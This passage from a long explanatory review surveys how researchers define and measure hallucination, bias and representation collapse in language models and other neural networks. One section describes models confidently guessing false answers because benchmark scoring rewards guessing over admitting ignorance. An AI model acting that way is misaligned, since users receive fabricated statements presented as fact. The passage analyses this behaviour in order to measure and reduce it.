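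The true funder is the hardest case to classify. If the training data name the agency, the statement is consistent with them and should not count as an extrinsic hallucination under HalluLens. But Bang and colleagues also describe intrinsic hallucination as including content that the input does not support, which would include the funder. If the training data do not name the agency and the model guessed correctly, *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) would still count the answer as a factual hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it. An earlier mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala is stricter. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it has no separate notion of truth and defines a fact as whatever occurs in the kind of documents the model learned from. Under this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that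 is absent from Wikipedia.

The invented citation raises a different question about how much text one label should cover. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) classes invented references as factuality hallucinations under Huang's scheme. Someone who scores whole answers would therefore count the output as a failure, while someone who scores each claim would record one correct number and one false reference.

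Other recent papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to describe causes. In *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026), intrinsic hallucinations come from a mismatch between the model's learned representations and the facts, and extrinsic ones arise when the model lacks access to outside knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between model-driven and knowledge-driven factors. Comparing "210 patients" with the source is not enough to tell which of these labels applies. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the confusion and limits its definitions to its own experiments.

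*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that scores on different hallucination benchmarks differ partly because the benchmarks define hallucination differently. A model that often adds true background information could do badly on a test of faithfulness to a source but well on a test of truth.

None of the four definitions includes the error's effect on the reader. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that a hedged error the user notices gets the same label as a confident one the user acts on. A student who cannot find the invented paper loses a few minutes, but a physician who believes the trial had 210 patients may trust its result too much.

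*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Yubin Kim, Hyewon Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical failures into factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. "210 patients" would be a factual error and the invented citation a fabricated source. Some categories describe the output and others describe how the model produced it, so a wrong diagnosis could be both a factual error and a result of incomplete reasoning. The taxonomy also conflicts with HalluLens. Advice that follows a withdrawn guideline is an outdated reference, but Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination if the model had learned the guideline in training. There is still little direct evidence in this field. Only five of the 21 sources in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language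 models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical studies or evaluations of models.

### Why pre-training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues use a statistical argument to explain why language models produce false statements. The 2025 version, which OpenAI published as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, opens with an example in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

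The argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can turn it into a judge by accepting the statements it rates above a certain threshold. A model that rarely generates errors must give most of its probability to valid statements, and it would therefore do well on this test. Conversely, if the judge often fails, the model must also generate errors. The researchers prove that

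error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The misjudgement rate is the share of test statements the judge gets wrong. The fraction compares the number of acceptable answers to a question with the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements it rates above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions with a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

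For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the judge gets 10% of the test statements wrong and δ is close to zero, the model must give false birthdays at least about 19.5% of the time (0.20 − 0.005).

Because birthdays follow no pattern, the researchers can derive a second bound from the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training.

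The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, then about a fifth of her future sightings will probably be of species new to her. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. These missing facts may include the funder of a small trial in Osaka, but certainly not the capital of Japan.

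Models can also repeat errors in their training data, and the paper describes other errors unrelated to rare facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

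An invented birthday, a miscounted letter and a repeated conspiracy theory all count as hallucinations under OpenAI's definition, because all three are plausible falsehoods. Their causes and remedies differ. The model should decline to give the birthday, but it could count the letters correctly if it reasoned step by step. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the related point that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. Some answers marked wrong are actually correct, because the answer key may lack a valid alternative.

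### Why tests that reward guessing preserve the problem

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on accuracy scores that give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of naming the Osaka trial's funder correctly, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns none. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way.

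They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. The 20% guess about the funder would score 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 9, or −7 on average, so the model should decline. If the model were 95% confident, it would average 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so it should answer. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring. They expect little from additional hallucination tests, because developers who compete on the main benchmarks would still have a reason to reward guessing.

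A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because the same scoring rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. The argument is limited because it treats all wrong answers as equally bad and barely addresses long answers that mix true and false statements. It also shows only that an incentive exists. Evidence from a particular model would be needed to determine how much of its guessing comes from benchmark scores and how much from its other training.

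### Disorder or expected behaviour?

It is normal for a model fresh from pre-training to give false birthdays. Pre-training teaches it to match the distribution of human text, and mathematically, a model that never made such errors would have to be badly calibrated. By Wakefield's "harmful dysfunction" standard, the errors may be harmful, but they aren't a dysfunction because no mechanism has failed.

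Developers present an assistant, by contrast, as a source of answers, so a false answer departs from its purpose. OpenAI argues that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be far less useful than a chatbot. The example of the invented species suggests that real models can also learn to decline, at least when the prompt offers the option.

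Manuals modelled on the DSM treat hallucination as a disorder of the individual model. DSA-1 divides it into subtypes, and Psychopathia Machinalis calls it "Synthetic Confabulation". The M-CARE scheme looks for causes in the Core or the Shell. If Kalai and colleagues are right, part of the cause lies outside any one model, in scoring rules that the whole industry shares. A diagnosis could still help an engineer repair a particular chatbot, but it would not explain why so many chatbots hallucinate.

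### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

The competing names each suggest a different mechanism. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, so "hallucination" suggests a fault in taking in information. The word fits a program that reads "120" and writes "210" better than one that invents a citation. OpenAI keeps the term but notes that the failure differs fundamentally from human hallucination.

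The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term to ChatGPT, arguing that its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than to track the truth. On this view, the same process produces true and false answers, so there is no special fault behind the false ones. This fairly describes the pre-training objective, but it is harder to defend as a claim about what happens inside trained models. The researchers at Anthropic and Ferrando's group changed whether a model answered by altering internal patterns linked to what it recognises or can recall, so its readiness to answer depends on something besides how convincing the text would be.

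"Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes patients with brain damage who fill gaps in memory with false accounts and do not intend to deceive. The word implies that the information is missing or out of reach, which matches the argument about rare facts. It fits a popular misconception badly, because the training data may contain that misconception many times over. "Fabrication" avoids the neurology, and about 40% of researchers preferred it in a survey cited by Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*

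Confabulation also has a technical sense. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used the word for arbitrary answers that change when someone repeats the same prompt. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it the same way and takes the changing answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai are confabulations in this sense. A model that named the same wrong funder every time would not be confabulating, however little information it had about the trial.

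### Attempts at a single definition

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that every hallucination is an inaccurate internal model of some world, made visible to the user. The "world" might be a document, a database or reality. The definition leaves the choice of world to the tester, who must state it in advance. In the Osaka case, the tester would have to choose between the one-sentence source and everything true about the trial. Naming the true funder could be an error only if the tester chose the source.

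The unified definition also excludes errors of planning and reward, and that boundary may be hard to apply. Suppose a model's internal state reflects that it lacks the funder's name, but it gives a name anyway because training rewarded guesses. Kalai and colleagues would call the answer a hallucination. Under the unified definition it might count as a reward error, and an observer who saw only the answer could not tell whether it was one.

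Kim and colleagues rely on behaviour instead. They define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, then ask the question again with different wordings, instructions and settings for how the program picks tokens. They call the error a "semantic illusion" if any version produces the right answer, and a confabulation if every version produces a confident wrong one. The first term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

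This reverses part of the earlier technical usage, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. The model that names the same wrong funder however the question is worded is confabulating according to Kim and colleagues, but not according to Farquhar's group. If its answers vary and one happens to be right, Farquhar's group would call this confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would not.

When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models, the methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This is some evidence that the test is valid and has practical value, since its labels predict how well correction works. The labels were also fairly stable, as about ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as 30, with a kappa of about 0.8. This kappa measures the test's consistency, not whether human raters agree.

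The labels still depend on which versions of a question the tester tries. One more rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. If a model never answers correctly but says "I don't know" to at least one version, the question goes into a separate category, expressed uncertainty. A confident false answer to the original question then does not count as a hallucination, even though the user who received it saw no sign of doubt.

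Few researchers yet make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

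## Bias: a failure that shows only across many outputs

A reader who knows the facts can recognise a false statement in a single output, but bias usually shows only when someone compares many outputs. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between equally qualified job candidates who differed in social class. Either choice was defensible in any one case, but the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. A model that ignored class would have done so about half the time.

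Some biased outputs are objectionable on their own, such as a reply that says women are bad at mathematics. To detect bias in the rest, a tester must decide which groups to compare and what to count. Two testers who decide differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Four things researchers call bias

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value. A program that added five years to every criminal sentence would have a large statistical bias but would treat rich and poor defendants alike. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested language models as judges and found that their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. It also found significant bias related to the defendant's wealth in 10 of the 13 models. The more accurate models tended to be more biased, so reducing a model's errors may not make it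 fairer.

A program can also make more mistakes about one group than another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues mention hate-speech detectors that flag harmless posts in African-American English and so censor the people who write them.

Stereotyped content may involve no mistake. If nine in ten nurses are women, a program that writes nine in ten fictional nurses as women has no statistical bias relative to the workforce. But it still repeats a stereotype, and someone who wants stories to widen children's ideas about work could reasonably object.

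Researchers divide the harm that bias does to people into allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs, loans or other resources unfairly, and representational harm, in which it demeans a group or ignores its existence. Unequal treatment does not always cause harm. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, imagine a model that offers flu shots to older adults before younger ones. Older adults are at greater risk, so ignoring age would be less fair. The review *AI biases as asymmetries* uses "bias" more broadly, for any asymmetry, good or bad. In this sense a language model needs bias to work, because it depends on some words occurring together more often than others.

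### How papers define their subject

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. About a third gave no ethical reason for studying bias and often discussed only the system's performance. Papers used "racial bias" both for embeddings that place African American names near unpleasant words, which disadvantages the people being written about, and for programs that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive, which disadvantages the people who write them.

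The papers' measurements often did not match their stated concerns. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. For example, researchers who studied embeddings would warn of unfair résumé screening without testing a résumé-screening program.

Later reviews give little sign of clear improvement. Ghosh and Wilson examined 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 offered only examples, and 94 evaluated or defined bias purely mathematically, for instance as a score on their own metric. Only three of the 189 papers offered a definition that explicitly followed the advice of Blodgett and colleagues. The 82% figure cannot show a trend by itself, because the sample includes papers from before 2020 and Ghosh and Wilson give two conflicting counts of how many came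 later.

In a smaller review of newer work, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) read 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias and similarly concluded that this research fails to define bias accurately and does not thoroughly explain why biased systems are harmful. The definitions that papers do give also differ. One paper treats cultural bias as worse performance on non-Western data, and another as a medical model's tendency to recommend Western treatments and omit traditional African ones.

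### Two fairness tests that conflict

Reasonable definitions of bias can conflict, so a precise definition does not settle whether a system is biased. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

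Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a program that predicts reoffending, the symbols mean:

- p, the base rate: the share of a group who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: among people rated high risk, the share who reoffend
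- FNR, the false negative rate: among people who reoffend, the share rated low risk
- FPR, the false positive rate: among people who do not reoffend, the share rated high risk

Northpointe's test, predictive parity, requires the same PPV in each group. ProPublica's requires the same error rates, FPR and FNR. The equation implies that if PPV and FNR are equal across groups but p differs, FPR must differ too, unless the program never wrongly rates anyone high risk.

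Suppose a program has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| FNR | 100/500 = 0.2 | 40/200 = 0.2 |
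| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

People rated high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, so the program satisfies predictive parity. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as a person in group B who will not reoffend.

Equal error rates would create the opposite problem. If the FPR in group B were also 0.20, with the same FNR, the program would rate 320 people in that group as high risk, but only 160 of them would reoffend. The PPV would be 0.5 in group B and 0.8 in group A, so a judge who treated every high-risk rating alike would be too harsh on group B.

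In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the program could have passed both tests only if it produced no false positives. It could also fail a third test, statistical parity, which requires the same share of each group to be rated high risk. In the example above, those shares are 50% and 20%. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity is hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to some decisions about jobs and university places.

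Two raters could therefore have the same complete data on a program and still disagree about whether it is biased. When a manual lists bias as a disorder, as DSA-1 does with "Bias Propagation Disorder", raters can be expected to agree only if the manual specifies which norm to apply.

### Whether internal measurements predict biased results

Bias would be easier to manage if developers could detect it inside a model before anyone used it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this idea on word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For each male word, it takes the average similarity to a set of career words and subtracts the average similarity to a set of family words. It adds up these differences, subtracts the same total for female words and divides the result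 by the standard deviation. A high score means that the embeddings link men with careers and women with families.

The researchers trained embeddings, recorded the WEAT score, and built a program that used the embeddings to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. They measured how much the program's precision and recall differed between groups. In hate-speech detection, precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the program flags. To get a range of scores, they made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They repeated this for two embedding methods, in English and Spanish.

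WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with gender bias in pronoun resolution when the embeddings came from word2vec, but no significant correlation when they came from fastText. In English hate-speech detection, there was no overall relationship, but the trend for recall was positive when the researchers had altered the embeddings after training and negative when they had altered the training text. The Spanish results showed no consistent relationship either.

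Part of the problem was that the internal and external tests measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words taken from the external tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronoun resolution but remained little or none for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program had a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) had already shown how much the test data matter. A strong correlation in an earlier experiment disappeared when the researchers ran the internal test on a different dataset from the external one, and the internal score then explained only 2.5% of the variation in the external score.

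More recent work on large language models has found stronger links. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun. They measured which occupation each model matched to the pronoun, first from the probabilities it assigned to the possible continuations and then from its answers to the same question in multiple-choice form. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose it for "he" than for "she". The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

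This finding revises the older one less than it seems to. Sivakumar and colleagues call the first measurement "intrinsic", but it uses the model's predictions on the same sentences and does not examine embeddings. The correlation also shows only that the same occupations stayed skewed in the same direction. In the largest Llama model tested, the average size of the skew fell from about 22% to 10% when the researchers used an ordinary prompt.

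*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) provides more direct evidence, because its measure comes from a model's internal representations of concepts. The measure correlated positively with every test of biased behaviour the researchers tried on two small Gemma 2 models. However, these results do not cover decisions about real applicants. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and says the studies that found stronger links mostly looked at generated text, such as summaries, and rarely at automated decisions.

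### Models that pass direct tests

Developers often train language models not to express prejudice, so a model may do well on direct questions and still show bias on indirect ones. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave almost no biased answers on existing tests. When a question did not give enough information to tell which of two people had done something, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

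They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. In one version for language models, GPT-4 had to label each of 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl". No single label, such as "boy" for physics, is objectionable. But of the seven subjects that GPT-4 labelled "girl", five were arts or humanities, and of the seven it labelled "boy", five were sciences. The score adds the stereotypical share of each group's labels and subtracts 1:

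5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every label fits the stereotype. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two job candidates should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. The word test predicted such decisions better than a measure based on embeddings.

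*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains that "implicit" and "explicit" describe how openly a model expresses a bias, not where researchers find it, so an implicit bias need not be intrinsic. The implicit bias in GPT-4's labels for school subjects, for example, is extrinsic because it appears in the output.

Larger models do not necessarily have less implicit bias. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that explicit bias fell as models and their training data grew, while implicit bias tended to rise. In a set of medical word tests, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found an average implicit bias score of 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Bai and colleagues also found more implicit bias in larger models, but not more bias in their decisions.

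That difference matters because an association may have no effect on how a model treats people. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. Each model divided 100 points among possible levels of status, such as the prestige of the university that a person with a given surname had attended. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. The models then assessed fictional applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed between versions of the same application. In five of the eight models, including Gemini, the difference between elite and common surnames was small enough to count as negligible under a limit set in advance.

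Models with stronger associations did not reliably favour elite applicants more. The correlation was 0.20, but eight models are too few to rule out a link. The points test may overstate the associations because it gave models no option to decline. When the instructions allowed models to answer that a surname was not enough to judge status, four of the eight always gave that answer.

The two studies' results may differ because of the information they gave the models. Bai and colleagues had the models write short profiles and then divide two roles between two people, so the models had little besides group membership to guide the choice. Abdullah X provided four kinds of relevant evidence about each applicant. A stereotype could have more influence when a model has little other information, but neither study tested this directly.

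A model that shows no bias based on names may still be biased by other signs of a person's background. Bhandari describes a study in which models assessed transcripts from Indian and British job seekers. Changing the names made no difference, but the models gave Indian candidates lower scores because of their style of English.

### Ten tests, ten rankings

External tests of bias do not all agree, so researchers lack a common standard for judging internal measurements. Guey and colleagues ran ten external tests of workplace gender bias on the same ten models. Eight detected bias. On the other two, which use direct questions about stereotypes, most of the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

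The eight tests gave inconsistent rankings of how biased the models were. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.07, no better than chance. The direction of the bias also differed between tests. Models mostly favoured women when they had to make a decision, but tended to follow traditional stereotypes in free writing and pronoun resolution.

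The tests may disagree because current models are too similar to rank. To check, Guey and colleagues added six older or weaker models. Some tests then became more consistent from one set of questions to another. The reliability of a test that asks models to describe imaginary people, for example, rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But agreement between the tests remained no better than chance, which suggests that they measure different things. The study could have missed weak agreement, because its main comparison covered only eight tests and nine models (the tenth refused to take one of the tests). If the disagreement is real, no single internal score could predict how all these tests rank the models.

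## Representation collapse: an internal change that can be harmful or harmless

Users can see hallucinations and bias in a model's output, but representation collapse happens inside the network and may have no visible effect. A network's representations have collapsed if it encodes different inputs in nearly the same way, or if the representations vary along only a few of the available dimensions. Each unit in a layer supplies one dimension, so a layer of 1,024 units represents each input as a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. If the points for all inputs lie close to a single line, later layers have little information for telling the inputs apart.

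Researchers use the word "collapse" for several such changes with different mechanisms, and one of them accompanies successful training.

### Effective rank

To measure how many dimensions a network uses, researchers give it many inputs and treat the resulting representations as a cloud of points in space. A standard calculation finds the direction in which the cloud extends furthest, then the next furthest at right angles to it, and so on. The singular value for each direction measures how far the cloud extends along it. A ball-shaped cloud has equal singular values, while a cigar-shaped one has one large value and several small ones.

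Effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed in 2007, reduces these values to one number. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, give the formula:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The expression in brackets is the entropy of the pᵢ, which is highest when they are all equal.

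Suppose a network has four dimensions and the singular values are (4, 4, 4, 4). Each share is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386, and the effective rank is exp(1.386) = 4. The values (13, 1, 1, 1) have the same sum, but the shares are 0.8125, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so the entropy falls to 0.689 and the effective rank to about 2. Ordinary rank counts every singular value above zero, so it is 4 in both cases.

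Papers calculate effective rank in different ways. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, points out that some versions square the singular values, which gives the largest one more weight. With squares, (13, 1, 1, 1) has an effective rank of about 1.1. The difference between versions can be much larger in practice. In a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, before Wang altered it, effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024 with squares and about 120 without. A single direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance because a few activations were extremely large, which is normal in such models. Anyone using only the squared version would have diagnosed severe collapse in a healthy model.

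### Dimensional collapse in image models

Much of the early work on collapse concerned self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. A program makes two altered copies of each photo, for instance by cropping one and changing the colours of the other, and trains the network to represent both similarly. The network could do this by giving every photo the same representation, which would be useless. Researchers call this complete collapse. Contrastive methods prevent it by also training the network to represent different photos differently.

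*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) showed that a milder problem remains, called dimensional collapse, in which the representations differ from one another but fill only part of the available space. The paper traces this to two mechanisms. Strong alterations to the training data can suppress a feature, so a network trained on heavily recoloured photos may stop encoding colour. Even without strong alterations, training tends to favour low-rank solutions.

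Low rank is usually a bad sign in this field. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes rank as a good proxy for performance on later tasks, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites similar findings for models that analyse images of diseased tissue. Developers can add a term to the training objective to keep effective rank in what *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) calls a "healthy band". In one of that paper's experiments, the rank stayed low despite this term because another part of the objective pulled the representations together more strongly.

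### Rank collapse in deep attention

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers include a step called attention. Attention recalculates each token's representation as a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text. Repeating this averaging across layers makes the tokens' representations more alike.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in a network made only of attention layers, the representations of all the tokens in a text can converge to a single one. Each layer averages the tokens' representations, using weights that depend on the representations themselves. As the tokens become more alike, so do the weights they use, which makes convergence very fast. Ignoring constants, each layer cubes the remaining difference, so a difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 after one layer and to 0.000000001 after two.

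Real transformers mostly avoid this through skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carrying the original differences forward. Their multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token separately, also slow the convergence. Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, does not protect against collapse. Later work by Wu and colleagues, which *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) summarises, showed that it can.

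In *Force without transmission* (2026), researchers deliberately caused rank collapse in small language models by weakening the skip connections. The collapse harmed the models, and 4,000 further training steps did not reverse it. Keeping the skip connections weak, they then tried five versions of an extra training term meant to spread the representations out again. None restored the rank in any of the eight cases in the main study.

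### Long inputs that a model cannot tell apart

A language model chooses its next token using the final-layer representation of the last token in the input. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that two different inputs can produce almost identical representations, under certain assumptions about how the model encodes position. One example is a string of ones and the same string with an extra 1 at the end. The longer the string, the less the extra digit changes the average of the token representations. Because computers store activations with limited precision, the two final representations round to the same numbers once the strings are long enough. The model must then respond to both strings in the same way, so it cannot count the ones correctly in both.

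In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference came close to the limit of precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the problem, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart. The researchers also gave Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, long strings of ones ending in 0 and asked for the last digit. At around 300 digits, it started to answer 1. These errors are consistent with the proof, but the internal measurements came from a different model, so they do not confirm that this mechanism caused the errors.

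Effective rank might not reveal this fault. Two particular inputs can share a representation while the rest of the cloud fills every dimension.

### Neural collapse in successful classifiers

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that sort images into classes such as "cat" and "truck". They continued training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and observed four changes in the last layer:

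- The representations of all training images in a class converged on the class average.
- The class averages became equally far apart, at the greatest possible angles to one another.
- The weights that produce the final decision lined up with the class averages.
- The decision became a matter of choosing the nearest class average.

They called this neural collapse and found it across seven datasets and three network designs. As it progressed, the networks generally became more accurate on new images and harder to fool with deliberately altered ones.

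A network in this state looks badly collapsed when measured by effective rank. Ten equally spaced points need only nine dimensions, just as the corners of an equilateral triangle need only two. In a 512-unit layer with ten equal-sized classes, complete neural collapse therefore gives an effective rank of 9, measured around the overall average. The network has discarded most of the differences between one cat and another, but those differences aren't needed to classify an image as a cat.

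A model would need the differences between images of the same class for other tasks, such as telling breeds apart. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which models with stronger collapse on the training images did worse on new images or new tasks.

A low effective rank is therefore not enough to diagnose a disorder. Similarly, a resting heart rate of 45 is unremarkable in an endurance runner but may explain why an elderly patient keeps fainting. Physicians interpret it using the patient's circumstances, how well the patient is functioning and the range found in comparable healthy people. *SADL* (2026) likewise compares each neural network training run with a healthy run at the same stage. An early check flagged 13 runs whose effective rank was less than half that of the healthy run. The paper also makes clear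 that a network's rank can drop without the network becoming less successful at its task. A category such as Jeong's "intrinsic-pathological" would thus require evidence of harm as well as an unusual internal measurement.

### Whether low rank makes language models worse

Effective rank can fall while a language model gets better. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it during the pre-training of two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia. Effective rank dropped sharply at first, when the models produced repetitive text, and then rose two- to threefold as they memorised short phrases. It later fell again while the models got better at answering questions.

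Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model loses dimensions. They removed the ten strongest directions from the representations of OLMo-2 7B, and its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions stayed at 97%. When they kept only the 50 strongest directions, accuracy fell to 31%. The model evidently needs information from the many weaker directions, so losing enough dimensions does cause failure. But this cut was artificial, so it does not show that the gradual compression during training is harmful.

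Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models with different settings to test whether low rank explains poor performance. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final representation into a score for each token. Models with higher rank tended to have lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But among models of one size with nearly equal loss, the rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. The rank of the final-layer representations varied little and did not explain the differences in performance either.

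Earlier researchers had blamed low rank for a decline in the performance of small Pythia models late in training. This decline is called "saturation", but it is different from activation saturation. In Pythia-14M, loss did worsen as rank dropped. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model that differed from Pythia-14M only in how it arranged attention. In that model, rank did not drop and loss did not worsen. When they used less training text and smaller batches (fewer examples per weight update), rank became much lower but loss still did not worsen. Low rank alone therefore cannot explain the decline. Batch size and other settings affect both rank and performance, so the two can change together even if neither causes the other.

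Developers often round a finished model's weights to save memory, a step known as quantisation. Some of the smallest models performed well despite very low rank but became much worse after quantisation, a weakness that testing only the original models would have missed.

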